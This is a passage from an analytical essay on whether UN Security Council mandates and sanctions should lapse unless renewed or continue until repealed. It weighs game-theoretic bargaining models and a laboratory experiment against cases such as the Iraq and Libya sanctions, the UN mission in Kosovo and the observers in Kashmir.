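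Another example in the draft concerns a body of three members. A simple majority would want the mandate in force 31% of the time. Suppose a rule meant to protect mandates still lets a majority start one but requires unanimity to end it. If the members voted only on current conditions, the mandate would be in force 45% of the time. Members who look ahead, however, almost never start one, so it is in force only 0.04% of the time.

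The Security Council differs from that body because its permanent members can also veto the start of a mandate. But the incentive is similar, which fits Galbraith's point that members may be wary of a resolution that will be hard to undo. Dziuda and Loeper find no such distortion under simple majority, where the same median member decides when to start and when to stop. This gives some support to Caron's modified voting clause, which reduces the risk a hesitant state takes by agreeing.

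Members who fear being unable to repeal a measure may also choose a worse one. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) models two veto players who choose between an efficient policy and one that is worse for both in all circumstances. Supporters of the inefficient policy will give it up more readily, so the less enthusiastic player may accept it while vetoing the efficient one. Both players can benefit from having the inefficient policy available, since otherwise they might agree on nothing.

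This happens mainly when conditions change quickly and the players are moderately divided. If they nearly agree, they can easily repeal the efficient policy, and if they are very far apart, even the inefficient one is too hard to repeal. Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest this may help explain why governments regulate pollution with detailed rules when a tax would be cheaper. In an international body, an end date might be a less wasteful way to reassure the hesitant state than a badly designed mandate.

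### When standing programmes do better

Other models favour the open-ended rule because they treat a different kind of change as the main problem. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to themselves. Spending on the public good is either discretionary, ending each period unless the parties make a new agreement, or mandatory, continuing until they change it. In the model, mandatory programmes lead to more spending on the public good. Judged in advance, they are also better for both parties if the parties are patient, power changes hands often and their views are not too far apart.

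In this model, the parties' values stay the same, but which party makes the proposals can change. When a programme expires, nothing remains in place without a new agreement, so each new proposer can use the other side's weak position to get more for itself. A standing programme protects whichever party is out of power, and neither knows which one that will be. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) illustrated the research with Social Security, since Republicans and Democrats disagree about the programme's value but neither can usually change it alone.

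The two groups of models don't really contradict each other, because they describe different situations. Dziuda and Loeper's lukewarm member has good reason to fear a permanent commitment when the usefulness of a measure varies. If the measure remains useful but bargaining power shifts, an end date reopens a settlement unnecessarily. Peacekeeping in an unstable country seems closer to the first situation and a long-running inspection system closer to the second, though real mandates usually involve some of each.

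In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) modelled two parties who had to agree on spending in each of two periods, where both the parties' values and the proposer could change. If all spending expired, the amount in the second period depended on who proposed it. If all spending continued, either the amount still depended on the proposer or the parties were stuck with the first period's amount.

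Combining the two could solve the problem. Suppose one party would ideally spend 6 this year and 3 next year, and the other 8 this year and 5 next year. They could agree to spend 7 this year, of which 4 is permanent and 3 is for this year only. Next year the fallback will be 4, and neither party will be able to change it, because one will object to any increase and the other to any cut.

With more than two periods, this simple combination isn't enough, but Bowen and colleagues show that suitable expiry dates can work. If the future is uncertain, the parties can instead tie spending to events, as some countries do with unemployment benefits. The equivalent for an international body would be a permanent core mandate with added temporary powers, or powers that depend on an agreed condition. Drafters would have to know roughly how needs will change, which is hard when the mandate is for a new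 problem.

### Duration as insurance

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains limited duration as a form of insurance. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos modelled states that expect to gain from an agreement but are unsure how future events will divide the gains. A risk-averse state may refuse to be bound permanently because the division could become unfavourable to it. If the agreement has an end date, the state can accept it now and renegotiate after seeing how the gains are divided.

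Renegotiation is costly, so the states want to limit how often they do it. In the model, they choose shorter agreements when they are more uncertain about the division of gains, and longer ones when renegotiation costs more. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos applied the same reasoning to a broad sample of international agreements.

Suppose an agreement fits perfectly when the states sign it, but after *t* years the annual loss from a poor fit is *at*. If the states renegotiate every *T* years at a cost of *k*, the average annual loss is *aT*/2 and the average annual cost of talks is *k*/*T*. The total is lowest when *T* equals the square root of 2*k*/*a*. If talks cost 8 and the annual loss grows by 1 each year, the best interval is four years. Quadrupling the cost of talks doubles the interval to eight years. Annual renewal therefore makes sense only if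 conditions change quickly or talks cost little.

The insurance works best if states agree to it before they know who will need it. Once one member is doing well under a mandate and another badly, the first has a strong reason to oppose a new end date. The value of an end date also depends on which risk a state faces. It protects a state that worries about being trapped in a mandate, but it creates a new danger at every renewal for a state that depends on the mandate for its security.

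### Hold-up at renewal

After someone makes an investment that is worth much more if a relationship continues, the other side can demand a share of the benefits in return for continuing. Economists call this hold-up. An investor who expects it may not invest.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to build a computing centre for a joint research organisation. The centre would cost 130 and bring the state benefits of 20 a year for ten years, but only while the organisation's mandate is in force. With a ten-year mandate, the benefits would total 200, giving the state a net gain of 70.

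Now suppose the mandate runs for two years, after which members vote on whether to renew it for the other eight. By then the state will have received 40, and the remaining 160 will depend on the vote. Another member with a veto demands half of that for its consent. The state does better to accept, since it can't recover the cost of the building and 80 is better than nothing. But its total would be only 120, less than the building cost, so if it foresees the demand, it won't build. With an initial term of three years, it would just break even.

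Bård Harstad found a similar effect in *Climate Contracts* (2012), a model of countries that negotiate emission limits and invest in clean technology. Under an agreement that covers only emissions, the countries invest too little when the agreement is short or close to expiring. The problem is smaller if they renegotiate well before the end date.

Open-ended mandates can also create hold-up. A permanent member with a reverse veto could demand concessions from the others in return for agreeing to end a mandate that has become a burden to them. With a sunset clause, the risk falls instead on those who have invested in the mandate's continuation, so a body that needs expensive buildings or specialised staff has a stronger case for a long first term than one that only issues rules.

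### Veto power with a standing fallback

*Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) examines, in theory and in the laboratory, how much a veto holder can gain when each decision becomes the default for the next. Three players divide a fixed sum in every round, and one has a permanent veto. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if the veto player and at least one other player vote for it. Otherwise, the previous round's division applies again.

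In the equilibrium that Nunnari describes, the veto player's share eventually approaches the whole sum. The veto player increases its share by taking tokens from one of the other two players with the other's support. Suppose the veto player has 30 of the 60 tokens, the second player has 30 and the third has none. The veto player can offer the third player a few of the second player's tokens, keep the rest, and pass the proposal with the third player's vote. In a later round, it can take the third player's tokens by offering a few of them to the second.

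The third player asks for more than a token or two, because a richer veto player will weaken everyone else in future. If *s* is the second player's current share and *δ* is the weight that players put on the next round, the third player will accept no less than *δs*/(3 − 2*δ*). When *δ* is 0.5, that is 7.5 tokens, which leaves the veto player with 52.5. The veto player's next proposal can raise its share to about 58. When *δ* is 0.75, its share grows more slowly but still grows, to 45 and then 52.5.

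Once one of the other players has nothing, the veto player's share can only stay the same or rise. The right to make proposals matters as much here as it did for the budget agency, because a veto player that can never propose keeps its original share but gains nothing.

An expiring budget could remove the veto player's advantage. Suppose everyone gets nothing in any round without an agreement, and each round allows only one proposal. The proposer can keep all 60 tokens because the others have no better alternative, so the veto player will average 20, like everyone else. This is an extreme case, because real negotiators can make counter-offers. Nunnari notes that in Eyal Winter's 1996 model of a single decision, the share going to players without a veto falls to almost nothing as players lose less by waiting.

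### What the students did

For the experiment, Nunnari recruited 96 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego between November 2012 and February 2013. Each of the eight sessions had twelve students in committees of three. Veto players kept their role for the whole session, but the committees changed between games. A round was worth 60 tokens, or $2. The computer chose the first fallback at random.

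After every round, a die roll decided whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was 75% in half of the sessions and 50% in the rest, which gave students in the 75% sessions more reason to think about later rounds. The table gives the share of rounds that ended in each kind of division.

| Division of the 60 tokens | 75% chance of another round | 50% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
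| Veto player has at least 40 | 36% | 43% |
| Another player has at least 40 | 7% | 10% |
| Veto player and one other share most of it | 29% | 30% |
| The two players without a veto share most of it | 4% | 2% |
| Each player has at least 15 | 23% | 15% |

The results fit the main prediction well. The veto player's average share rose during a game, and it rose more slowly in the more patient committees. Once veto players had at least 40 tokens, they still had at least 40 in the next round 98% of the time in patient committees and 97% of the time in impatient ones. All other kinds of division were much less likely to persist.

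The students were slower to exploit one another than the theory predicts. In theory, a division that gave each player at least 15 tokens should not have survived the next vote, but such divisions survived 80% of the time in patient committees and 55% in impatient ones. This may be partly because the game has more than one equilibrium. Nunnari shows that when *δ* is above 0.68, some divisions that give every player a share can last. That could explain the result in patient committees but not in impatient ones, where a preference for fairness or an aversion to risk seems more likely.

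Players also rejected many proposals, which they would not do in equilibrium. Nunnari's counts imply that proposals from veto players passed 64% of the time in patient committees and 81% in impatient ones. Proposals from the other players passed 51% and 56% of the time. Their successful proposals gave the veto player an average of about 4 extra tokens in patient committees and 7 in impatient ones, although in theory they never need to raise the veto player's share to win its vote.

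Experiments on single decisions point to another drawback of the veto. In experiments summarised in a *Dissertation abstract* on veto bargaining games, committees divided a sum that shrank by either 50% or 5% whenever a proposal failed. Committees with a veto player took longer to agree than committees without one, and proposals from veto players attracted less consensus than proposals from other players. A veto can do harm even when the members finally agree, if the delay uses up the mandate's remaining time.

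The students in Nunnari's experiment could not discuss their proposals freely. Nunnari cites newer experiments on repeated bargaining, by Baron and colleagues in 2017 and Agranov and colleagues in 2020, in which communication changed what players regarded as fair and helped them sustain strategies based on past behaviour, but neither tested a veto. Nunnari's experiment supports the claim that veto holders gain under a standing fallback. It gives no direct evidence that a sunset clause would prevent those gains, because it did not compare a standing budget with an expiring one.

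### From students to states

Models are useful for checking whether an argument's conclusion follows from its assumptions. The three-state example, for instance, shows that an end date can help a mandate's supporters rather than weaken them if they write the renewal. Experiments can test whether people respond to the incentives when nothing else interferes. The students in Nunnari's experiment mostly did, though the stakes were small and they had little time to think.

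Bargaining between governments differs greatly from Nunnari's game. His players divide a fixed sum, so one player's gain is always another's loss, whereas a peacekeeping mission may benefit every member of the Council. States also trade votes on one subject for favours on another, so fourteen members could win over the fifteenth with a favour unrelated to the mandate, or the fifteenth could demand one.

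Most of these models also assume that players ignore the past, apart from its effect on the current fallback. Nunnari defends the assumption for large legislatures, where members come and go. It is much less convincing for the permanent members of the Security Council, who have been dealing with each other since 1945. A state that vetoes a popular renewal may face retaliation years later, and a state that gives up a reverse veto may expect something in return. Such expectations could lead to more cooperation than the models predict, or to long feuds.

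The formal fallback may also differ from the real one. When many states ignore an embargo, as they did with Rhodesia, a reverse veto protects a much weaker measure than its text suggests. In the three-state example, the mission might legally be at 7 while its actual size has dropped to 4. High would then welcome a compromise at 5.

The effect that Dziuda and Loeper describe is particularly hard to observe in governments. A state that opposes an open-ended mandate because it fears a later reverse veto may say only that the proposal is premature. If the sponsors then drop the proposal, the state's opposition does not appear in the voting records, as with any hidden veto.

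## Missions and sanctions that continue until repealed

In the bargaining models, one veto holder that likes the existing mandate can keep it in place for as long as it wants. The Security Council's open-ended measures come closest to testing this. Each of the first four measures below had at least one government that wanted it to end early, and the fifth has a scheduled review.

| Measure | Clause on ending | Who wanted it ended | Who resisted | Outcome |
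|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Iraq, from 1990 | Oil ban to lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed; regular reviews | France, Russia, China | United States, United Kingdom | Mostly ended in May 2003, after the invasion |
| Sanctions on Libya, from 1992 | Review every 120 days | Libya, African and Arab states | United States, United Kingdom, later France | Suspended in 1999, ended in 2003 |
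| UN mission in Kosovo, from 1999 | Continues unless the Council decides otherwise | Kosovo, United States | Serbia, Russia, China, France | Still open |
| Observers in Kashmir, from 1949 | None | India | Pakistan | Still open |
| Residual mechanism for the criminal tribunals, created in 2010 | Continues after each two-yearly review unless the Council decides otherwise | No member consistently | Not tested | Continued after every review from 2016 to 2024 |

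### Iraq and the meaning of compliance

After the Gulf War, the Council kept its sanctions on Iraq in place, and in Resolution 687 of April 1991 it set out how they might end. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every 60 days, in light of the Iraqi government's general conduct and its compliance with "all relevant resolutions". Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraq's exports, which were mostly oil, would have "no further force or effect" once Iraq had met the requirements on weapons of mass destruction and a compensation fund was in place.

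Paragraph 22 resembles a trigger termination, except that the Council itself decided whether the condition had been met. *The 2004 Roundtable on UN Sanctions against Iraq* (Wallensteen, Staibano and Eriksson, 2005) says the oil embargo would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. A permanent member could veto that finding like any other substantive decision. The paragraph therefore narrowed what members were supposed to consider without reducing a permanent member's power to block the end of the embargo.

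By 1995 France, Russia and China thought that Iraq was close to meeting the terms of paragraph 22. MERIP reported that the United States and Britain would not accept lifting sanctions in stages and wanted Iraq to comply with every relevant resolution first. Some members thought these included Resolution 688, on Iraq's treatment of its own people, which set no precise test of compliance. France replied that only resolutions under Chapter VII, the Charter's chapter on enforcement, could count. Both camps also had other interests at stake. France and Russia were already discussing oil exploration with Baghdad, and Russia wanted its debts repaid, while the Clinton administration feared that Congress would attack any softening as weakness.

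Both sides quoted the chief inspector, Rolf Ekeus. He said that the monitoring system was in place and being tested, but he doubted that Iraq had told the truth about its past biological and chemical programmes.

The 60-day reviews made little difference, as members disagreed and the sanctions stayed in place. In September 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating with inspectors, the Council suspended the reviews in Resolution 1194.

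End dates may weaken leverage over a target, but Iraq shows that the reverse veto can too. In March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq also had to prove its peaceful intentions, which she thought it would never do under Saddam Hussein. The United States could block the lifting of sanctions on its own, and several of the officials and scholars whom Wallensteen and colleagues brought together in Uppsala thought that her position removed Iraq's main reason to cooperate. In their account, Iraq had given up a large part of its illegal weapons capacity by 1997, partly because it hoped sanctions would soon be lifted under paragraph 22.

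It's hard to say how much Albright's 1997 speech affected Iraq's cooperation with the inspectors. Some participants believed that every American administration had wanted regime change, in which case she only said aloud what Baghdad already assumed. Iraq had also been giving the inspectors incomplete answers well before 1997.

Inspections stopped in December 1998, when the inspectors left just before an American and British bombing campaign, and did not resume for almost four years. The Council tried to restart them in December 1999 with Resolution 1284, on which China, France and Russia abstained. It offered to suspend the economic sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with a new inspection body, but Iraq refused. Each suspension would have lapsed unless the Council renewed it, so the United States could have brought the sanctions back by vetoing a renewal.

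### Easing the embargo without ending it

Members who could not repeal the embargo could still make exceptions to it. Resolution 986 of 1995 created the oil-for-food programme, under which Iraq sold oil and spent the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods under UN supervision. According to MERIP, the idea was revived in 1995 mainly for fear that some Council members might otherwise call for lifting the sanctions altogether.

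The embargo had no end date, while the relief ran in phases of about six months and stopped unless the Council extended it. MERIP argued that planning for such short periods encouraged short-term responses when the country needed new water, power and health systems. The sanctions committee could also hold up individual orders, and the American representative did so most often, usually arguing that the goods might have a military use.

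The veto kept the existing sanctions on Iraq in place even when governments that had supported them wanted changes. In mid-2001, Britain and the United States proposed freeing most civilian trade and tightening controls on smuggling. Russia, which wanted a path to lifting the sanctions entirely, threatened a veto, and the sponsors dropped their draft. The Council adopted a version of the plan in Resolution 1409 in May 2002.

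The argument for ending the embargo rested heavily on the deaths of children. In 1999 UNICEF published a survey of 24,000 households in government-controlled Iraq. It estimated that deaths of children under five rose from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–89 to almost 131 in 1994–99. In the Kurdish-run north, which was under the same UN embargo, mortality fell from 90 to 72 per 1,000 between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Defenders of the sanctions blamed the difference on Saddam Hussein's government. Opponents of the sanctions could answer that the north received far more aid per head.

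The rise in child deaths that both sides were arguing about may never have happened on that scale. In a 2017 article in *BMJ Global Health*, the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared the UNICEF figures with several surveys carried out after 2003, and found no sign in the later surveys of a huge and lasting increase in child deaths after 1991. They concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 survey. Governments at the time were therefore relying on figures that now look badly wrong, and the estimates of hundreds of thousands of dead children are not a sound measure of the harm done by the reverse veto. The sanctions still did great harm, since wages lost most of their value and public services in some regions almost ceased to work.

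### How the Iraq sanctions ended

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 and then asked the Council to lift the sanctions, since they now governed the country. For a few weeks, the two sides swapped positions. Russia said that inspectors should first certify that Iraq had no banned weapons, as the resolutions required, and France proposed suspending the sanctions instead of fully repealing them. Either country could prolong the embargo by blocking repeal, as Washington had done for a decade.

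On 22 May 2003 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1483 with fourteen votes in favour and Syria absent. The resolution ended the trade and financial sanctions on Iraq, kept the arms embargo and gave the oil-for-food programme six months to wind up. The Council ended these sanctions because the government they targeted no longer existed. It never completed the process laid down in Resolution 687, in which it would find that Iraq had complied and then release it from the sanctions.

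### African states and the Libya sanctions

The United States and Britain accused two Libyans of the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. France suspected Libyan officials of bombing a French airliner over Niger a year later. In Resolution 748 of March 1992, the Council banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it, and in 1993 it added financial measures. The Council would review the sanctions every 120 days, but they would last until it decided that Libya had complied. Libya found allies willing to break the embargo.

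Libya offered to send the two suspects to a neutral country for trial. The United States and Britain insisted on a Scottish or American court, and repeated reviews left the sanctions unchanged.

In June 1998 the heads of state of the Organization of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union, decided in Ouagadougou that their governments would stop applying the sanctions on Libya from September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country by the July review. The governments would immediately stop applying the sanctions to religious and humanitarian flights and to the organisation's own business. Several African leaders then flew to Libya in breach of the ban.

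The African states argued, as part of their legal case, that the United States, Britain and France were parties to the dispute and should have abstained under Article 27(3) of the Charter. Resolution 748 had passed with only ten votes, so it would have failed without those three. The argument was weak, because the duty to abstain does not cover sanctions. But the African states didn't need to win in court, because an air embargo works only if other countries refuse to let the planes fly.

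In late August, a few days before the deadline, the United States and Britain proposed a trial under Scottish law in the Netherlands. The Council endorsed this in Resolution 1192 and changed the rule for stopping the sanctions, which would now be suspended as soon as the Secretary-General reported that the suspects had arrived and that Libya had satisfied the French investigators. No member could veto the suspension, which followed in April 1999. The timing suggests that the African threat mattered, but there were other pressures too. The International Court of Justice had ruled in February 1998 that it could hear Libya's case against the two governments, and many relatives of the victims wanted a trial.

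The sanctions on Libya had been suspended but not repealed, and the attempt to repeal them led to an unusually open use of the reverse veto. By August 2003 Libya had agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families, and Britain proposed lifting the sanctions for good. France threatened to veto the draft until Libya offered more to the families of those killed over Niger, who had received far less. Britain put off the vote while they negotiated. The Council lifted the sanctions on 12 September by thirteen votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining. This is the hold-up problem described earlier, though most outsiders would have some sympathy for France's demand.

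Defying sanctions is a crude remedy. It worked in 1998 because dozens of states acted together, the sanctions depended on their cooperation, and they set a condition that the other side could accept. But states can also use defiance to help a target escape sanctions it deserves, and defiance makes the Council's next embargo easier to ignore.

### Kosovo: a mission that outlived its job

After NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999, the UN Security Council placed Kosovo under a UN administration, known as UNMIK, and authorised a NATO-led force, KFOR. *Resolution 1244 (1999)* established both for an initial period of twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise", so the twelve-month limit has no effect. This suited the NATO members at the time, because Russia or China could otherwise have ended KFOR's mandate after a year by vetoing a renewal.

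Kosovo declared independence in February 2008. The United States, Britain and France recognised it, but Russia and China did not, so there was no prospect of a new resolution. As the United Nations (2008) reported that July, the Secretary-General reconfigured the mission anyway to give the European Union a larger role in police and justice work under a UN umbrella. The Council debated his decision but left Resolution 1244 unchanged.

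UNMIK no longer governs anything. The Secretary-General's report to the Council (United Nations, 2026) lists UNMIK's priorities as promoting security, stability and respect for human rights. In practice, the mission reports to the Council, keeps in touch with both governments and runs projects that bring the communities together, such as a multi-ethnic centre in Pristina. Its budget for the year to June 2026 was $50.3 million, of which about $46 million was for the mission itself (UN General Assembly, *Financing of the United Nations Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo*).

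Governments have called for UNMIK to be closed or shrunk before. UNMIK's *Security Council Welcomes 'Free and Fair' Kosovo Polls* records that Kosovo's government joined key Council members in asking for the mission to end after an earlier Kosovo election. Between 2016 and 2019, Britain complained to the Council that the mission was growing when it should be shrinking (Hickey, *We all recognise the important work that UNMIK has done*).

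The United States has since become much blunter. At the Council's April 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Kosovo* (2026), the US representative said UNMIK had roughly 300 civilian staff and eight military officers, and called it an overfunded "peacekeeping mission without peacekeepers". Kosovo's foreign minister wanted to turn the mission into an office that would help Kosovo join the UN. Serbia's foreign minister called the mission indispensable and wanted the Council to strengthen it.

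The permanent members were still divided in October. *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën* (Sufaj, 2026) reports that the United States again asked for UNMIK to end, while Britain asked for a strategic review of its role, tasks and funding. France and China supported keeping the mission. In the spring, Russia had opposed any change to the mandate or budget, according to Security Council Report's *Kosovo Briefing* (2026). The briefing also notes that UNMIK is the only peace operation with an open-ended mandate that regularly comes before the Council.

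Russia or China could each keep the Kosovo mission open alone through the reverse veto, but the United States might fail to close it even if nobody had a veto. In April, China, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Greece spoke for keeping the mission, and France and Russia held the same view. A resolution to close it would therefore need the votes of all nine remaining members, including Britain and Denmark, which had asked only for a review, and Panama, which had just stressed the mission's continuing role. Caron's modified voting clause, with its threshold of twelve, would not have closed the mission either. A sunset clause would have, because the United States could have vetoed the next renewal against the wishes of most of the Council.

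Washington also has reason to be careful about what it requests, because the same sentence keeps both UNMIK and KFOR going, and the American representative praised KFOR in the same speech. Any draft resolution that reopened the sentence would give other members a chance to bargain over the troops.

### Cutting the money instead

The veto does not apply in the General Assembly, which decides the UN's budget and can pass it with a two-thirds majority. A government that can't close a mission can therefore try to cut its funding. For the year from July 2026, the Secretary-General proposed to cut UNMIK's budget by 8.6%, or about $4 million. At the Council's October 2025 meeting, Russia had "categorically" objected to lower funding and staffing, according to the United Nations' *For Kosovo's Future, 'No Alternative' to Normalizing Relations between Belgrade, Pristina*. Yet on 30 June the Assembly's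 budget committee adopted the mission's financing without a vote. The American delegate welcomed the "long overdue streamlining" of the mission, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis*.

Unpaid contributions have probably shrunk UNMIK more than the formal cut has. Many states pay the UN late or not in full, and in the same debate China pointed to the large arrears of the United States, the biggest contributor. UNMIK's head told the Council in April that the mission had reduced its filled posts by almost 30% because of the cash crisis. No member voted for that reduction, and the shortage hit missions that the United States supports as well as the one it wants to close.

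Budget cuts can shrink UNMIK but not end it, because Resolution 1244 still obliges the Secretary-General to maintain some civil presence in Kosovo. Serbia and its allies can still point to the resolution as the legal framework for a settlement, which may matter more to them than the number of staff.

### The observers in Kashmir

The UN Military Observer Group in India and Pakistan is much older and quieter. Its first members arrived in January 1949 to watch the ceasefire line in Kashmir. In Resolution 91 of 1951, the Council decided that the group should continue but set no end date. After another war, India and Pakistan agreed in 1972 on a Line of Control that mostly followed the ceasefire line.

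India holds that the observers' task concerned the earlier line and ended when that line was replaced. It has lodged no complaints with them since 1972 and restricts their movements on its side, though it still hosts them. In 2014 it asked them to leave the government bungalow in New Delhi they had been using rent-free. Pakistan rejects India's view and still reports violations. The Secretary-General holds that because the two countries disagree about the mandate, only the Council can end it.

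India is judging for itself whether a mandate has lapsed, as Britain did over Rhodesia. It isn't clear that a reverse veto is why the UN military observer group in Kashmir continues. China, a close partner of Pakistan, would probably oppose closing it. But the Council has never voted on the question, and a few dozen observers cost too little for most governments to want a quarrel with Pakistan over them. The group has no end date and has lasted for over seventy-five years with hardly any debate, whereas under a sunset clause somebody would have had to argue for it at every renewal.

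### Does a scheduled review change anything?

One remedy for this kind of neglect is to require the Council to review a mandate regularly but let the mandate continue by default. The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals works this way. The Council created it in Resolution 1966 of 2010 to finish the work of the courts for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, and said that it should be small, temporary and shrinking. Its initial term was four years from July 2012. After that term, the Council reviews its progress every two years, and the Mechanism continues for another two years after each review unless the Council decides otherwise.

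Legally, this provision works like the Kosovo clause with scheduled reviews added, and a single permanent member could keep the mechanism open by vetoing its closure. In practice, the reviews have had more effect than those on Iraq. The mechanism has to report on its progress and estimate how long its remaining tasks will take, and Council members use the resulting resolution to give it instructions. Russia, the most persistent critic, abstained in the reviews of 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024 and did not try to stop them.

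The review also matters because the prosecutor's term is fixed, and the Council has usually appointed the prosecutor in the review resolution. A permanent member that vetoed the resolution would leave the mechanism in existence without a prosecutor. This gives the members a reason to agree on a resolution every two years, which the reviews of the Iraq sanctions never did.

By the 2026 review, the mechanism had finished its main courtroom work. It had delivered its last major appeal judgment in May 2023, and a few months later it indefinitely halted the trial of Félicien Kabuga, a Rwandan accused of financing the genocide, because he was unfit to stand trial. Its remaining work was mostly supervising sentences, protecting witnesses, helping national prosecutors and keeping the archives. In Resolution 2740 of 2024, the Council had asked the Secretary-General for options on moving some of these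 tasks elsewhere, with a report due by the end of 2025. The prosecutor's term and the mechanism's current two-year period both ran to 30 June 2026. By default, the mechanism would then continue to mid-2028, but the prosecutor's post would fall vacant unless the Council acted. An end date alone would have been a poor substitute for a plan to hand the work over, because somebody must still supervise the remaining prisoners.

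### Repeals that never reach a vote

No permanent member ever cast a veto to keep the Iraq or Libya sanctions in force, and none had vetoed the closure of the missions in Kosovo or Kashmir by the end of 2025. Counting vetoes therefore would not show the reverse veto's role in these cases. France's 2003 threat is documented because the British draft was public and the two governments argued openly. The American and British refusal to release Iraq from sanctions is evident from speeches and from reviews that changed nothing. Other hidden vetoes may have left no record.

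A measure can last a long time for reasons other than the reverse veto. A repeal might lack the nine votes it needs, as may be true for Kosovo, or nobody may care enough to propose one, as seems likely for Kashmir. To tell these causes apart, a historian would need to know how all fifteen Security Council members would have voted on a repeal that was never drafted.

The Council has lifted some open-ended sanctions without a veto, though the well-known cases are the ones that went badly. It voted unanimously to end the arms embargo on South Africa in May 1994, within weeks of the country's first democratic election. In September 2001 the United States kept its own sanctions on Sudan but abstained, which let the Council end the UN sanctions. By then the Council had turned towards time limits, more because of Iraq than any other case.

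## Missions and sanctions that lapse unless renewed

The Council first gave an embargo an end date in May 2000. Ethiopia and Eritrea had gone back to war over their border on 12 May, and five days later the Council unanimously banned arms sales to both. Paragraph 16 of *Security Council resolution 1298 (2000) on the situation between Eritrea and Ethiopia* (2000) limited the ban to twelve months, after which the Council would decide whether the two governments had complied and whether to extend it. The United Nations' *Council Calls on States to Prevent Sale, Delivery of Arms* (2000) described the limit as provisional, and the resolution announced no general policy.

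France, Russia and China insisted on the twelve-month limit because they had tried for five years to loosen the open-ended sanctions on Iraq and failed. They had more leverage over a new embargo, since any of them could veto it. The United States still disliked end dates, but it wanted the Council to act during the fighting. Without an agreement there would have been no embargo, which is probably why the United States accepted the limit.

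A year later the Council let the embargo lapse, so no government had to vote to let the two armies rearm. The two countries had signed a peace agreement in December 2000, and UN News' *Security Council will not renew arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea* (2001) reports that the Council urged them to spend on reconstruction instead of weapons. The Arms Control Association noted that states could now make new arms deals with both countries, and that Russia, Bulgaria and Belarus had supplied one or both of them before. A week before the embargo ended, the committee overseeing it was still asking six countries to investigate reports.

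Three more time-limited measures followed within a year. The Council banned diamond imports from rebel-held Sierra Leone for eighteen months and extended its sanctions on the Taliban for twelve months. It also imposed a fourteen-month arms embargo and a twelve-month diamond and travel ban on Liberia.

### Was the change permanent?

In *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (2002), the legal scholar Lutz Oette argued that time limits restore the veto to the members who oppose a measure. He expected the Security Council to keep to its new practice of setting them.

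The first exception came in January 2002, the month the article appeared, when the Council adopted Resolution 1390 on al-Qaida and the Taliban. The resolution replaced the twelve-month limit with a twelve-month review, after which the Council would either let the measures continue or improve them. The text didn't mention ending them. Four months after the attacks of 11 September, no permanent member seemed worried that the United States might prolong sanctions on al-Qaida.

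Oette's forecast has held up best for civil wars. The Council set end dates for its sanctions on the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2003, the Central African Republic in 2013, South Sudan in 2015, Mali in 2017 and Haiti in 2022. It set none for North Korea or Iran in 2006 or for Libya in 2011, and France, Russia and China voted for all three. In Yemen, the asset freezes and travel bans lapse unless the Council renews them each year, but the arms embargo on the Houthis has no end date.

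In March 2023 the Council gave the Sudan sanctions an end date after eighteen years without one, a very late move in the direction Oette predicted. So the permanent members never adopted a general rule against open-ended sanctions. They seem to weigh the risk of a reverse veto case by case, and to worry about it less when they all want the target contained.

### Renewals that failed

The Council usually renews missions and sanctions before they lapse, and few people outside the UN notice. It has renewed the force in Cyprus since 1964 and the observers on the Golan Heights since 1974, usually for six months at a time. The failures described below are unusual.

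| Mandate | Veto | For, against, abstaining | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive force in Macedonia | China, 25 February 1999 | 13, 1, 1 | The country was stable, and other regions needed the money more |
| Observers in Georgia | Russia, 15 June 2009 | 10, 1, 4 | The draft cited a resolution affirming Georgia's territorial integrity |
| Investigation of chemical attacks in Syria | Russia, 24 October 2017 | 11, 2, 2 | The investigators' next report was not out yet |
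| The same | Russia, 16 November 2017 | 11, 2, 2 | The investigators' methods were flawed |
| The same, for 30 days | Russia, 17 November 2017 | 12, 2, 1 | As before |
| Aid across Syria's borders | Russia, 11 July 2023 | 13, 1, 1 | The deliveries violated Syria's sovereignty |
| Sanctions on Mali | Russia, 30 August 2023 | 13, 1, 1 | Mali wanted them lifted, and the expert panel was biased |
| Expert panel on North Korea | Russia, 28 March 2024 | 13, 1, 1 | The sanctions themselves needed regular renewal |

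China gave a different reason for its veto, but most diplomats saw it as punishment for Macedonia's recognition of Taiwan a month earlier. The force of about a thousand troops had watched Macedonia's northern and western borders since the early 1990s, and both the government and the Secretary-General wanted it to stay. Its mandate ended on 28 February 1999. NATO started bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March, and more than 300,000 refugees from Kosovo entered Macedonia that spring. A small border force could not have prevented that, so it is hard to establish what practical harm the veto did.

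Georgia is a clearer case. Russia had recognised Abkhazia as independent after the 2008 war and would not accept even a two-week extension of the UN observer mission that referred to Georgia's borders, so about 130 observers left after almost sixteen years. A European Union mission continued in Georgian-controlled territory, but the authorities in Abkhazia would not let it in.

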